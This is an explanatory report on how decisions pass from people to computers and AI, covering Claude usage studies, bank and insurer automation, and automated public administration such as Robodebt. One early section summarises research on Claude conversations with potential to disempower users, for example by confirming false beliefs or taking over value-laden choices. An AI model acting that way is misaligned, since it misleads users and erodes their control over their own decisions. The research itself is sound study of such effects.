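AI companies can observe what people ask AI to do, which employers' surveys leave out. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with its AI model, Claude, to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Claude itself also classifies how the person and the model share the work.

In the Index, automation means the user hands over a task and takes the result, perhaps after passing back an error message. Augmentation means the user works through the task with Claude, learns from Claude or asks it to check the user's own work. The first edition, in February 2025, covered conversations in the consumer application, of which 43% were automation and 57% augmentation. Later editions also cover requests that other companies' programs send to Claude directly, so their totals are not comparable with those of the first.

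Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Index to test whether the kind of AI use matters for jobs, comparing occupations by overall use, automation and augmentation at the same time. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, and the association weakened steadily with age. Higher augmentation was not associated with lower growth, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. They consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might affect employment, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern. The result holds with data from releases up to April 2026. But the Index covers Claude users in general, so it does not show how the firms in the ADP sample used AI.

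Classifying a use of AI as automation or augmentation also doesn't show whether the AI made a decision or only assisted. Someone who tells Claude to translate a contract has automated a task but has not delegated the decision whether to sign it. If a manager spends an hour discussing with Claude which of two employees to dismiss, and then follows its suggestion, the conversation would probably count as augmentation. The automation share could therefore fall while AI's influence over decisions grows.

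*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly for a loss of control by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their values, or their actions conflict with those values. An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to have one of these effects, for example by confirming a false belief or by taking over a choice that depends on the user's values.

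Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as making disempowerment more likely. Rates were highest outside technical work, in areas such as relationships and health. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send Claude's text almost word for word.

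The researchers also examined user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. User satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard, at least when people judge a conversation soon after it ends.

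These rates cannot be used to estimate how many decisions people have handed to AI, because the study distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Under its definition, someone who follows accurate advice that fits their own values is not disempowered, however often they do so. A caseworker who accepted every recommendation from a reliable system might never be counted as disempowered, even though the system would determine every outcome. The sample also consists of consumer conversations, so it leaves out the software that insurers, banks and agencies build into their own procedures.

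Both the Index and *Who's in Charge* count conversations without weighting them by the importance of the decisions involved, so a request for a dinner recipe counts the same as a request for advice on closing a factory. If AI took over a few hundred decisions as important as a factory closure, the percentages would hardly change.

The transcripts also do not usually show what the user did next. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly measure the potential for disempowerment, although some users returned to say that they had sent a message and regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Workplace transcripts have the same limitation. When a caseworker asks Claude to draft a letter refusing a benefit, the conversation can look the same whether the caseworker had already studied the claim and refused it or sent the draft without opening the file. The employer's case records could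 show which happened if they include when the caseworker opened the file and what changed between the draft and the letter.

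## Office automation in banks, insurers and firms since the 1950s

Private firms began to computerise clerical work decades before generative AI, so researchers have had time to track the effects on both jobs and decision-making. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would move decisions up to top management and thin out the middle of organisations. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) explains the reasoning behind such forecasts. Middle managers were thought to mostly pass information between the top and the people running daily operations, which computers could now do. A few would rise to jobs with broader control, while most would sink into structured, routine work, leaving the organisation shaped like an hourglass.

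The forecast covered both staff numbers and authority, and later research shows that one part can come true without the other.

### Insurance companies

Insurers were among the first businesses to use computers. *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry*, a mid-1960s bulletin from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports the results of two postal surveys. Among the companies that answered the more detailed survey, two had a computer at the end of 1954, 126 at the end of 1960 and 226 at the end of 1963, including some with machines on order. Employment at insurance carriers rose by about 32% between 1954 and 1964, much faster than non-farm employment overall, because a richer and larger population was buying more insurance.

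Computers slowed the growth of office staff. In companies that had completed the conversion, annual growth fell from 4.2% to 2.4%. Over ten years, an office of 1,000 people would grow to about 1,510 at 4.2% and 1,270 at 2.4%. That is a large difference of about 240 jobs, but the payroll would still grow in both cases. Companies reported needing fewer tabulating-machine operators at about 70% of computer installations, and they generally adjusted by retraining staff and waiting for others to leave.

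Whisler returned to the question of authority in a 1970 study based on interviews at 19 insurance companies. According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, the study found that computerisation had reduced the number of management levels, centralised decision authority and made middle managers' work more routine. The forecast about authority was therefore fairly accurate in an industry whose total employment had grown by a third. However, the employment figures and the interviews do not cover the same firms, and interviews depend on what managers noticed.

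The Bureau of Labor Statistics was instead concerned about jobs. A 1962 law required the Secretary of Labor to develop ways of detecting the effects of automation on manpower in advance, which the bulletin calls an "early warning system". One question came closer to the content of the work by asking each company which of 22 data-processing operations a computer handled. The median answer in 1963 was nine. However, a list of operations does not show who makes the decisions behind them, such as who sets the premium in "premium billing".

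### Why the studies disagreed

Authority did not move upwards everywhere. *Computing and Organizations* (Attewell and Rule, 1984) reviewed the research and called the evidence "fragmentary and very mixed". Some case studies had found that decisions moved to the top, and others that they moved down. There was also evidence that computers sometimes left the distribution of power unchanged.

In one case, decision authority shifted while the total number of staff stayed the same. Crowston, Malone and Lin (1986) studied the merger of two divisions responsible for pay and benefits, whose employees used computer conferencing, an early form of group messaging. Pinsonneault and Kraemer report that decision authority became more centralised, the number of middle managers in the line of command fell and the number of specialists higher up rose. The merger may explain part of this, since merged divisions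 rarely need two sets of managers.

Other studies found the reverse of what Leavitt and Whisler expected. After a shoe manufacturer introduced computers, its clerical staff fell by 17% and its managerial staff rose by more than 22%. Among 110 manufacturers in New Jersey, automation was associated with more managers and more levels of management. Decisions in those firms tended to be made locally when the computers were in the plants or divisions, and centrally when they were elsewhere, generally at head office. Rowe (1984), in *The Impact of Computers on the Work Organisation*, describes how large mainframes had centralised companies, while cheaper minicomputers and online terminals decentralised them because departments could buy and run their own.

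Pinsonneault and Kraemer conclude that the effect of computers on the number of middle managers depends on who already holds power. Top managers who control both the computing budget and the organisation's other decisions tend to use computers to reduce that number, while middle managers who control both use them to increase it. If they are right, it helps to know who chose a system and who can change its settings, which an observer can find out before any jobs change.

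In the same period, some firms also centralised work while others dispersed it. The consultancy Butler Cox Foundation (1987) described an insurer that moved premium collection from its salesforce to a small central department supported by information systems. The salesforce shrank as a result. A manufacturer divided its central research and development group among its product divisions, partly because design software had become cheap. Appelbaum and Albin, in *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work*, found insurers using the same kinds of technology to try out both tighter control of narrow jobs and decentralised decision-making.

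Some early studies also incidentally tested whether other personnel records would reveal a transfer of decisions. When a power company computerised its customer accounts, authority moved upwards and several higher-level jobs that involved minor decisions disappeared. Overall job grades did not change, so a review of grades would have missed the shift. At a radio and television manufacturer, a new production-scheduling system made the middle managers who used it directly more influential and more important to their colleagues, but gave them less choice about what to do.

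Attewell and Rule wanted researchers to survey representative samples of organisations instead of arguing from single cases. A later study surveyed such a sample of 184 computerised private firms. Rule et al. found in detailed interviews that computing appeared to encourage "closer, more precise control by management". This finding supports part of the 1958 forecast.

### One technology in two departments of a bank

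The best-documented case is a large US bank that *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) calls Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank began to photograph every cheque as it passed through a sorting machine, so that employees could work from a digital image instead of searching for the paper cheque. Software also tried to read the amount, and by 1999 it succeeded with about 57% of the images. The economists interviewed workers and managers in two departments and obtained the bank's records of staffing, productivity and pay.

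The deposit department, downstairs, handled ordinary cheques. Before the change, a proof machine operator removed the staples, typed in each amount, added up the deposit and tracked down any error. Afterwards the bank divided this job into four parts. One group of workers prepared the cheques, the computer read the clear amounts, a second group typed in the amounts it could not read, and a third, the image balancers, looked for errors.

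The exceptions department, upstairs, dealt with the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stop-payment requests and large cheques whose signatures had to match a card on file. Each clerk originally handled one type of problem. A clerk who noticed a doubtful signature filled in a form, and the cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached someone who could make the final decision. One manager said that people "checked their brains at the door". After consulting the clerks, managers made each one responsible for every kind of exception on a block of customer accounts.

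| | Deposit processing | Exceptions processing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before | 67 for 1 million cheques a night (1988) | 650 for 65,000 exceptions a day (1994) |
| Staff after | 148 for 2.8 million cheques a night (1998) | 470 for 65,000 exceptions a day (end of 1996) |
| Change in staff per unit of work | −21% | −28% |
| What happened to the jobs | Divided into narrower ones | Combined into broader ones |

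In both departments, headcount was a misleading guide to human influence. Downstairs, the number of employees more than doubled, because the bank had bought other banks and had far more cheques to process, but most of the jobs became narrower. Upstairs, the bank needed 180 fewer people for the same work, and those who remained had more scope for judgement. The bank laid off no one in either department. In exceptions processing, about 30% of the staff had been leaving each year anyway.

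Pay and job classification gave a more accurate picture. Average hourly pay in the upstairs exceptions department rose from $10.64 to $13.50 after adjusting for inflation. The share of staff in posts classed as requiring independent work, initiative or supervision rose from 20% in 1993 to 35% in 1998. Autor and colleagues considered whether the bank had reclassified people to avoid paying them overtime, but found no sign of this in their interviews. Both measures are indirect. A direct measure would be the number of levels an exception passes through before someone settles it, or the share that the first clerk settles alone.

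The technology did not determine the new jobs. The exceptions department reorganised before the imaging system arrived and by the end of 1995 needed only 530 people, so about two-thirds of the saving came from the reorganisation. Other banks bought the same technology and kept their exceptions clerks in specialised jobs. A forecast of who will decide therefore needs to consider both what a system can do and what managers want from the remaining staff. In this department, managers wanted better service for customers who had a problem.

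### Cash machines and bank tellers

Economists often cite bank tellers as evidence that automation need not destroy jobs. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, argues that new technology mostly moves workers into new jobs rather than replacing them entirely. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 20 to about 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI* (Creators), which summarizes Bessen's findings, puts the growth in urban branches at 43%. The two changes almost cancel out. If nothing else had changed, urban branches would have had about 7% fewer tellers in total (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93).

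In the table below, the national figures for 1985 and 2002 come from econlife (2015), those for 1970 and 2010 from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and the latest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*.

| Year | Bank tellers in the US | Cash machines in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 | – |
| 1985 | 500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 352,000 |
| 2010 | About 600,000 | – |
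| 2025 | 339,200 | – |

The number of tellers held up for decades and then fell by more than 40% in 15 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall by another 13% by 2035. The sources may count tellers slightly differently, but the recent decline is not a result of combining them. Data USA's *Tellers* uses a consistent, lower count, which fell from 397,607 in 2014 to 248,195 in 2024.

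The usual account leaves out what happened to tellers' decisions. Before paying out cash, a teller has to be satisfied that the customer is the account holder and that the account contains enough money. If in doubt, the teller can refuse or call a supervisor. A cash machine checks a card, a code, the balance and a daily limit. Each withdrawal that moved from the counter to a machine therefore moved a small decision from the teller to the people at the bank who set the machine's rules. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines grew almost sixfold, while the number of tellers rose by 5%.

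The loss of judgement was probably modest, because it is usually obvious whether to allow a withdrawal, and tellers gained other work. Bessen describes how cash handling became less important and dealing with people more important, as tellers who knew their customers could help to sell them profitable financial products. Selling takes skill, so the job may have improved in that sense. But a teller who persuades a customer to apply for a loan does not decide whether the bank grants it, so a job can become more skilled while the person doing it has less power over outcomes.

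Teller numbers would also have given a late warning that machines were taking over the approval of withdrawals. They were still rising long after cash machines had become common, and fell only when many customers had moved to online and mobile banking. A bank could have tracked the change as it happened by using its transaction records to calculate the share of withdrawals that staff approved.

### Credit scores and automated underwriting

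Lending decisions are weightier. A loan officer traditionally looked at an applicant's income, debts and past borrowing and judged whether they would repay. In mortgage lending, the loan officer usually dealt with the borrower and an underwriter made the formal judgement. Both could decide how much an old missed payment mattered, or whether a steady job made up for a small deposit. They could use this discretion to help a good borrower with an unusual history, or to turn someone away out of prejudice.

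A credit score replaces part of this judgement with a number, calculated from a person's borrowing record, that ranks applicants by how likely they are to fall behind on payments. The lender decides what to do at each score level. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves the 600 with the highest scores automatically, rejects the 150 with the lowest and sends the other 250 to an officer. Officers decide 25% of the applications. If the bank later sends them only 100 of the 1,000, their share falls to 10%, even if the bank employs just as many officers.

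In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting programs. The lender enters the borrower's details, and the program either indicates that the loan meets the buyer's standards or refers it to an underwriter. Within about a decade, most lenders were using such programs. A lender could still approve a referred loan, but its staff had to make the case for it by hand. Clerks in the Polish job centres also had to do extra work if they disagreed with the computer.

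Much of the authority over ordinary mortgages passed from lenders to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. People there decided how much risk to accept, and statistical models determined which borrowers fell within that limit.

Official US figures put the number of loan officers at a little over 200,000 in the mid-1990s, when the count included loan counsellors, and at about 370,000 in 2006. By 2010 it had dropped to roughly 290,000. Employment grew strongly while automated underwriting spread, and fell when the housing market collapsed. The figures follow the demand for mortgages. They do not show the change in who judged the borrower, because the job title stayed the same. The share of applications that neither the score nor the program settled would have shown that change year by year.

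### Asking managers who may decide

Most of the measures so far come from a firm's own records. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) instead asked managers which decisions they were allowed to make. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, the resulting paper, also offers an explanation for the conflicting results of earlier decades.

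Their starting point is a theory of management by exception, in which employees deal with the problems they understand and pass the rest to a superior. In a simplified version, suppose a certain kind of problem comes up n times a year. Asking a superior costs h hours each time, and learning to solve it costs c hours a year. It pays to leave the decision with the employee if

c < n × h.

If a machine fault occurs ten times a year and each call to head office takes two hours, asking takes 20 hours a year. If learning to handle the fault takes an employee 30 hours, it is better to ask. Software that gives the employee better information might cut the learning time to ten hours, and then the decision moves down to the employee. A fast internal network might cut each call to half an hour, or five hours a year, and then the decision moves back up to head office. Both changes count as computerisation,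 so studies that treated computers as a single technology could reach opposite conclusions.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could spend on equipment without approval from headquarters. They also asked who made decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing, and scored each answer from 1, if headquarters decided alone, to 5, if the plant manager did. The researchers converted all four answers to standard deviations above or below the average for all firms, and used the mean as a measure of the plant manager's autonomy. To measure production workers' autonomy, the interviewers asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks.

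Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines data on orders, stock and production. Workers had more autonomy in firms with computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal data networks. Firms that already trust their plant managers might buy more planning software. The economists therefore also used differences that firms did not choose, such as their distance from where the software originated and the cost of telecommunications in their country, and the results became stronger.

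The spending limit is an especially useful measure of decision authority because researchers can adjust it for inflation and compare it over time. If a plant manager could spend $50,000 without approval in one year and only $5,000 five years later, authority has moved upwards, whatever has happened to staff numbers.

The scale's main weakness for studying automation is that it measures only how decisions are divided between the plant manager and headquarters. Suppose planning software recommends how much material to order, and the manager accepts the recommendation every week without involving headquarters. The manager could truthfully report full formal authority over ordering and would get the highest score for autonomy, although the software determines the order. Some of the higher autonomy that Bloom and colleagues found in firms with planning software could come from cases like this,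 which their questions cannot distinguish from cases in which better information led the manager to a better decision.

It would help if the interviewer, after asking who may hire a shop-floor worker, also asked whether software ranked the applicants and how many of the last ten people hired were not its first choice. If a manager always hired the first choice, the answer would not show whether the manager agreed with the software each time or never looked further, but it would at least identify the firms whose files someone should examine.

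## Public agencies whose computers decide cases

Tax offices, benefit agencies and similar public bodies decide huge numbers of nearly identical cases under detailed laws, which makes their decisions easier to program than a plant manager's. The Dutch student grants agency took about twenty years to go from officials who judged each applicant to a computer that decided almost every case, and its job titles changed only at the end of that period.

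### Dutch student grants from the 1960s to the 1990s

Officials at the State Student Grants Department originally decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. According to Bovens and Zouridis, most of them knew their students, because mostly the same people applied every year. They sometimes phoned a student or asked a dean about the student's progress. If a shopkeeper kept poor accounts, they estimated the family's income. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student didn't need a grant. The main check on these officials was that a superior had to sign their decisions.

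In the mid-1960s, the agency's first computers only stored information and printed the officers' decisions. But to automate each step, the agency had to standardise the step before it. To print decisions from templates, it had to sort them into categories. With fixed categories, officers could assess more cases by a standard method. This method required the same information about everyone, so the agency standardised data collection too. The growing number of applicants also encouraged standardisation. Politicians and administrators approved the rule changes and the spending on computers, but they never openly debated whether they wanted the overall result.

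By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. The Student Finance Act of 1986 laid down the assessment in detail, and a new agency, the Informatiseringsbank, replaced the allocating officers with form processors, who typed in the students' forms. The computer decided each case and printed the letter. A person assessed the case only if the student objected. Around 1996, after complaints from students and from staff who found the work monotonous, the agency reorganised again. Applicants increasingly sent in their own data by floppy disk, modem and internet, and the typing jobs began to disappear too.

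| Period | What staff did with an application | What determined the grant | Job title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1960s | Judged the student's talent and means | The officer's judgement | Allocating officer |
| Mid-1960s to 1970s | Judged within a growing set of standard categories | The officer's judgement, within narrower limits | Allocating officer |
| Early 1980s | Accepted or rejected the computer's proposal | The program, in practice | Allocating officer |
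| From 1986 | Typed in the form | The program | Form processor |
| From about 1996 | Less and less, as applicants entered the data | The program | System designer, help desk worker |

A staff list would have shown allocating officers until 1986, several years after they had lost most of their influence over the outcome. Bovens and Zouridis give no staff totals for the agency. Because the number of applicants was growing, it could have employed as many people in the early 1980s as before, or more. Posts did eventually disappear, and Bovens and Zouridis write that hundreds of case managers have vanished from agencies of this kind. In the grants agency, however, the loss of posts could have served as a warning only after Parliament had written the new arrangement into law.

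Decisions on Dutch traffic fines moved to computers on a different timetable, in a single step in 1990. Until then, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could choose between a warning and a fine. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor and then a judge could consider the circumstances. The police and prosecutors began to computerise their records in the late 1970s, but people continued to judge the cases until a new law and a new computer system were introduced in 1990. Cameras now record most speeding, police clerks enter the data, and a central collection agency sends out the fine without anyone assessing the case. A prosecutor looks at it only if the driver appeals.

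Counting computers in the 1980s would have wrongly suggested that decisions about traffic fines had already been automated. When that change came in 1990, a count of police officers would probably not have revealed it, because traffic is only part of police work.

### Staff who handle every case and decide none

Bovens and Zouridis use the two cases to distinguish three types of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and judge their cases, and computers only keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through a computer that structures or makes the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases, and the remaining staff design the systems, manage production or deal with questions and objections.

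They expect this change mainly in large, centralised agencies that apply laws of the form "if these conditions hold, pay this amount". They leave open whether it will reach teaching, nursing or most police work.

The types are based on how much staff are involved in individual cases, not on whether staff decide them. The grants agency of 1986 counts as screen-level because its staff typed in the forms, even though they had no say in the outcome. An auditor who asked whether an employee handled each application would have been told "yes" in both 1960 and 1986.

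### Did authority pass to machines or to other people?

The student grants case illustrates the claim by Bovens and Zouridis that discretion passes to the people who design the system. Designers had to turn the rules on travel expenses into code, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to this claim in *Automated Discretion* with two more Dutch cases. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of cases in the child benefit scheme, which had just under 2 million claimants. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a risk of fraud or because the case had an international aspect that the database did not cover. At the tax administration, the computer decided about 90% of the 11 million returns citizens submit each year, leaving about 1.1 million for officials.

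Both programs only calculate, using formulas that people chose. In principle, people could predict each result and change the rule, so they still hold the authority. Zouridis and colleagues also find that ministers and top managers keep formal control while software developers and data analysts gain discretion. At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes improvements, which management accepts or rejects. The developers have no formal power to decide, but they shape much of the software. Their position resembles that of the well-informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model.

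It can be hard to find anyone who knows the rule behind a decision. Engineers had added to the child benefit and tax systems for years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. The data often come from another organisation. Employers' payroll programs and the tax administration's computer produce an official income figure for each citizen, and other agencies use it to settle means-tested benefits, usually without checking it. If the figure is wrong, nobody at the agency using it has made an error of judgement, and the designers of the system that produced it may never have considered that benefit.

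Software also chooses which cases people see. Officials at the tax administration get the returns that its fraud-risk rules flag. People wrote those rules, but the administration has announced that it will replace the rules with data analysis. If a model finds the risk patterns by itself, no person will have chosen which kinds of taxpayer get an official's attention. That would be closer to a real transfer of this part of the decision to machines.

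Staff who still work on cases may keep more discretion than the software seems to allow, for instance by choosing how to enter the facts. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Automation was associated with less perceived freedom to decide, stricter application of the rules and more attention to colleagues' opinions, but the loss of perceived freedom did not explain the changes in behaviour. A staff survey can therefore detect an effect of automation on how free inspectors feel, but it is a poor guide to how they treat the businesses they inspect.

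### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts on tax data alone, relied on averaging. A program divided employer-reported income evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the recipient had declared. If the recipient did not give an acceptable explanation for the difference, the system raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. If her employer reported $13,000 for the whole year, the program assumed she had earned $500 in each of the 26 fortnights. It then treated her as having failed to declare $500 a fortnight while on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. The law based benefits on the income a person received in each fortnight.

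*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints the commission's overview, which describes how the department tried to keep its own staff out of the process. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told officers to send callers to the website. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. At this stage there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them, according to the commission's report, as quoted in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023).

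Some of the officers' old work went to the public. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that the task of collecting and entering old pay data had shifted "almost entirely to the customer". Recipients had to find payslips up to six financial years old. The Dutch students who entered their own data had also taken over work from officials. Such work appears on no payroll, so when an agency sheds it, a change in the agency's own staffing can be the only sign of automation.

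The online system worked so badly that the department ended up bringing in large numbers of short-term and labour-hire workers to deal with enquiries. When the government stopped using averaging in November 2019, at least 750 staff began identifying the people affected, which one official called a "highly manual process", according to The Canberra Times' *Hundreds of staff on robodebt clean up but few answers*.

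The agency's average staffing was 29,837 in 2016–17, and its target for 2023–24 was 26,692, about 11% lower, according to the Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Services Australia Index 2023-24 Supplementary Budget Estimates*. Such counts leave out labour-hire workers and don't show in which years a program was raising debts.

The type of contract staff held may have mattered more than their number. Alistair Waters, national president of the public-service union CPSU, told a parliamentary committee that permanent employees who objected to Robodebt moved to other duties. He also said that about 800 labour-hire workers were in the group that raised debts, according to *Services Australia battling large scale transformation and an APS IT talent shortfall*. InnovationAus' *‘Serious problem’ with Services Australia’s tech* reports the union's statement that permanent staff had fallen from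 95% to 79% of the agency's workforce. The union has an interest in permanent jobs, and its evidence does not prove that the department moved people to silence them. But workers are less able to refuse an instruction when an agency can easily let them go, and headcount does not measure this.

Recipients and whistleblowers took the problem to the media in late 2016, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* to a Senate inquiry. Some recipients also won at a tribunal, whose members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Two court cases in 2019 ended the practice. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

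The department had a much earlier warning from its own analysis, which found in 2014, before the scheme began, that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Ombudsman's office nevertheless concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time, but the rules the program followed were unlawful.

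Real authority in Robodebt had passed from compliance officers to other people. The program was a fixed set of business rules, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of it as "extremely rigid". The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Ministers who knew nothing of the plan's history could therefore approve it without knowing what they were approving.

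The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Neither headcount nor a measure limited to autonomous machines would have revealed this concentration of power among a few senior people.

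### Michigan, the Dutch childcare affair and Sweden

Michigan's unemployment agency also treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent out a questionnaire when they differed. If the claimant did not answer in time, the system could find fraud without any staff involvement. After lawsuits and a state audit, the agency reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings. It reversed 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the roughly 23,000 that involved staff. The findings that involved staff were wrong less often, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the 44% error rate means that some human involvement was far from enough.

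In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment. A risk model selected applications for checking, but officials decided the cases, although the affair is often described as a scandal about an algorithm. The officials read the law so strictly that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake. A count of decisions made without a person would have left out these cases. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the affair to light. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

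In 2020 Sweden's national auditors examined automated decisions on parental benefit, personal income tax and learner drivers' permits. They concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient and their decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to check the results.

### Consistency and cases that no rule foresaw

More uniform decisions are an advantage of automation. The Dutch computer did not pay women less for being able to sew, and it could not take into account who had come by car. Research cited by Bovens and Zouridis found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where support was only partial and officials relied on it too much. Zouridis and colleagues add that large agencies now work faster and more fairly in many respects, because an individual official's prejudice no longer affects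 who gets a benefit.

Automated decisions disadvantage people whose circumstances the rules do not cover. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver gave convincing evidence that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the 1990 system, the law no longer allowed this and the agency had no means of doing it. Wrong decisions can also be difficult to correct. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn and could only add a note that it was wrong.

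Applying a rule consistently is valuable only if the rule is sound. A biased officer harms the applicants whose cases that officer decides, and a colleague may decide the next case differently. But Robodebt applied the same unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people.

Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from the rules when they produce an unjust result, and a right to ask for a staff member to assess one's situation. Both remedies depend on employees who have the authority to change an outcome and the time to study the case. An agency could provide them with few such employees if hard cases are rare, but not with staff who only process forms, however many it has.

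### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

In Australia's welfare system, software kept making decisions after the law had given the choice back to people. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who do not meet conditions such as attending appointments. Critics have long suspected that it automates decisions that public servants used to make, according to Power to Persuade's *The TCF is a serious failure of public administration*.

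A 2022 amendment gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment. But nobody changed the program, so the system went on cancelling payments as before and officials gained no authority in practice. The failure had affected 964 people by July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* asks why the responsible department took so long to discover it.

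Appeals can lose their value in a similar way. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), some newer Australian programmes don't let a reviewer, even at the tribunal, replace a decision they find wrong. The reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. The article argues against these programmes, so its account needs checking against the rules.

In Rotterdam, by contrast, welfare staff still meet claimants. Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis, *The Digital Welfare State*, describes a mixture of personal and digital contact. A claimant's first contact is now an online form instead of a conversation, and later exchanges are largely about checking and completing the data. Kersing writes that data-driven systems have gained a leading role in decisions that used to rest on the caseworker's discretion. The research is qualitative, so it does not measure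 how many decisions have moved from staff to systems. But in the office it describes, the presence of staff who meet the public does not show whether they or the systems make the decisions.

### Measuring automated decisions in an agency

The most direct measure for such agencies is

share closed without human assessment = cases closed without a person assessing them ÷ all cases closed.

Human assessment means that someone examined the facts and could have reached a different outcome. Typing in a form or verifying an address does not count. By this definition, the share of cases the Dutch grants agency decided without human assessment would have risen from zero in the 1950s to nearly 100% after 1986. The early 1980s are harder to classify because officers could still reject the computer's proposal. An agency in that position also needs to know how often its officers do so.

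The Dutch figures of 77% for child benefit and about 90% for tax returns come close to this measure. The measure can change even when the law and staff numbers stay the same. If the tax administration adjusted its risk rules so that 95% of returns went through automatically, officials would lose another 550,000 decisions a year, even if they all kept their jobs and spent longer on the remaining returns.

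When an agency closes a case, it has to record how it did so. Australian officials told the Senate in 2019 that they had no data set of people whose debts had been calculated by averaging income, although the department had produced a count for the online system in January 2017. The measure also does not capture the influence of software that selects cases for officials to review, as in the childcare affair, so the agency should publish how it selects those cases.

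A second figure is the share of automated decisions that a person reopens on appeal, and the share of those that the person changes. Only appeals in which the reviewer can set the outcome should count. A low rate is ambiguous, because people may accept a correct decision or fail to challenge one they cannot understand. Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. To address this problem, an agency can have trained officials decide a random sample of closed cases again, including cases nobody appealed, without seeing the computer's answer. The 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts was a test of this kind, and it gave a clear result before the scheme sent any letters.

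Finally, someone outside the development team should be able to see who may change the rules in the code. A useful log would record who proposed each change, who approved it and which legal provision it implements. Such a log would have shown who chose the interpretation of the Dutch travel-expense rules. An auditor should also check the statute book for amendments with no matching entry in the log, because the fault in the Australian jobseeker system was that nobody had made a required change.

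## People who approve what a system recommends

Where staff can still reject a system's recommendations, an agency can calculate the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff change. This takes little work because case records usually contain both the recommendation and the outcome. But a low rate doesn't show whether reviewers studied each case and agreed with the system or approved its recommendations without looking.

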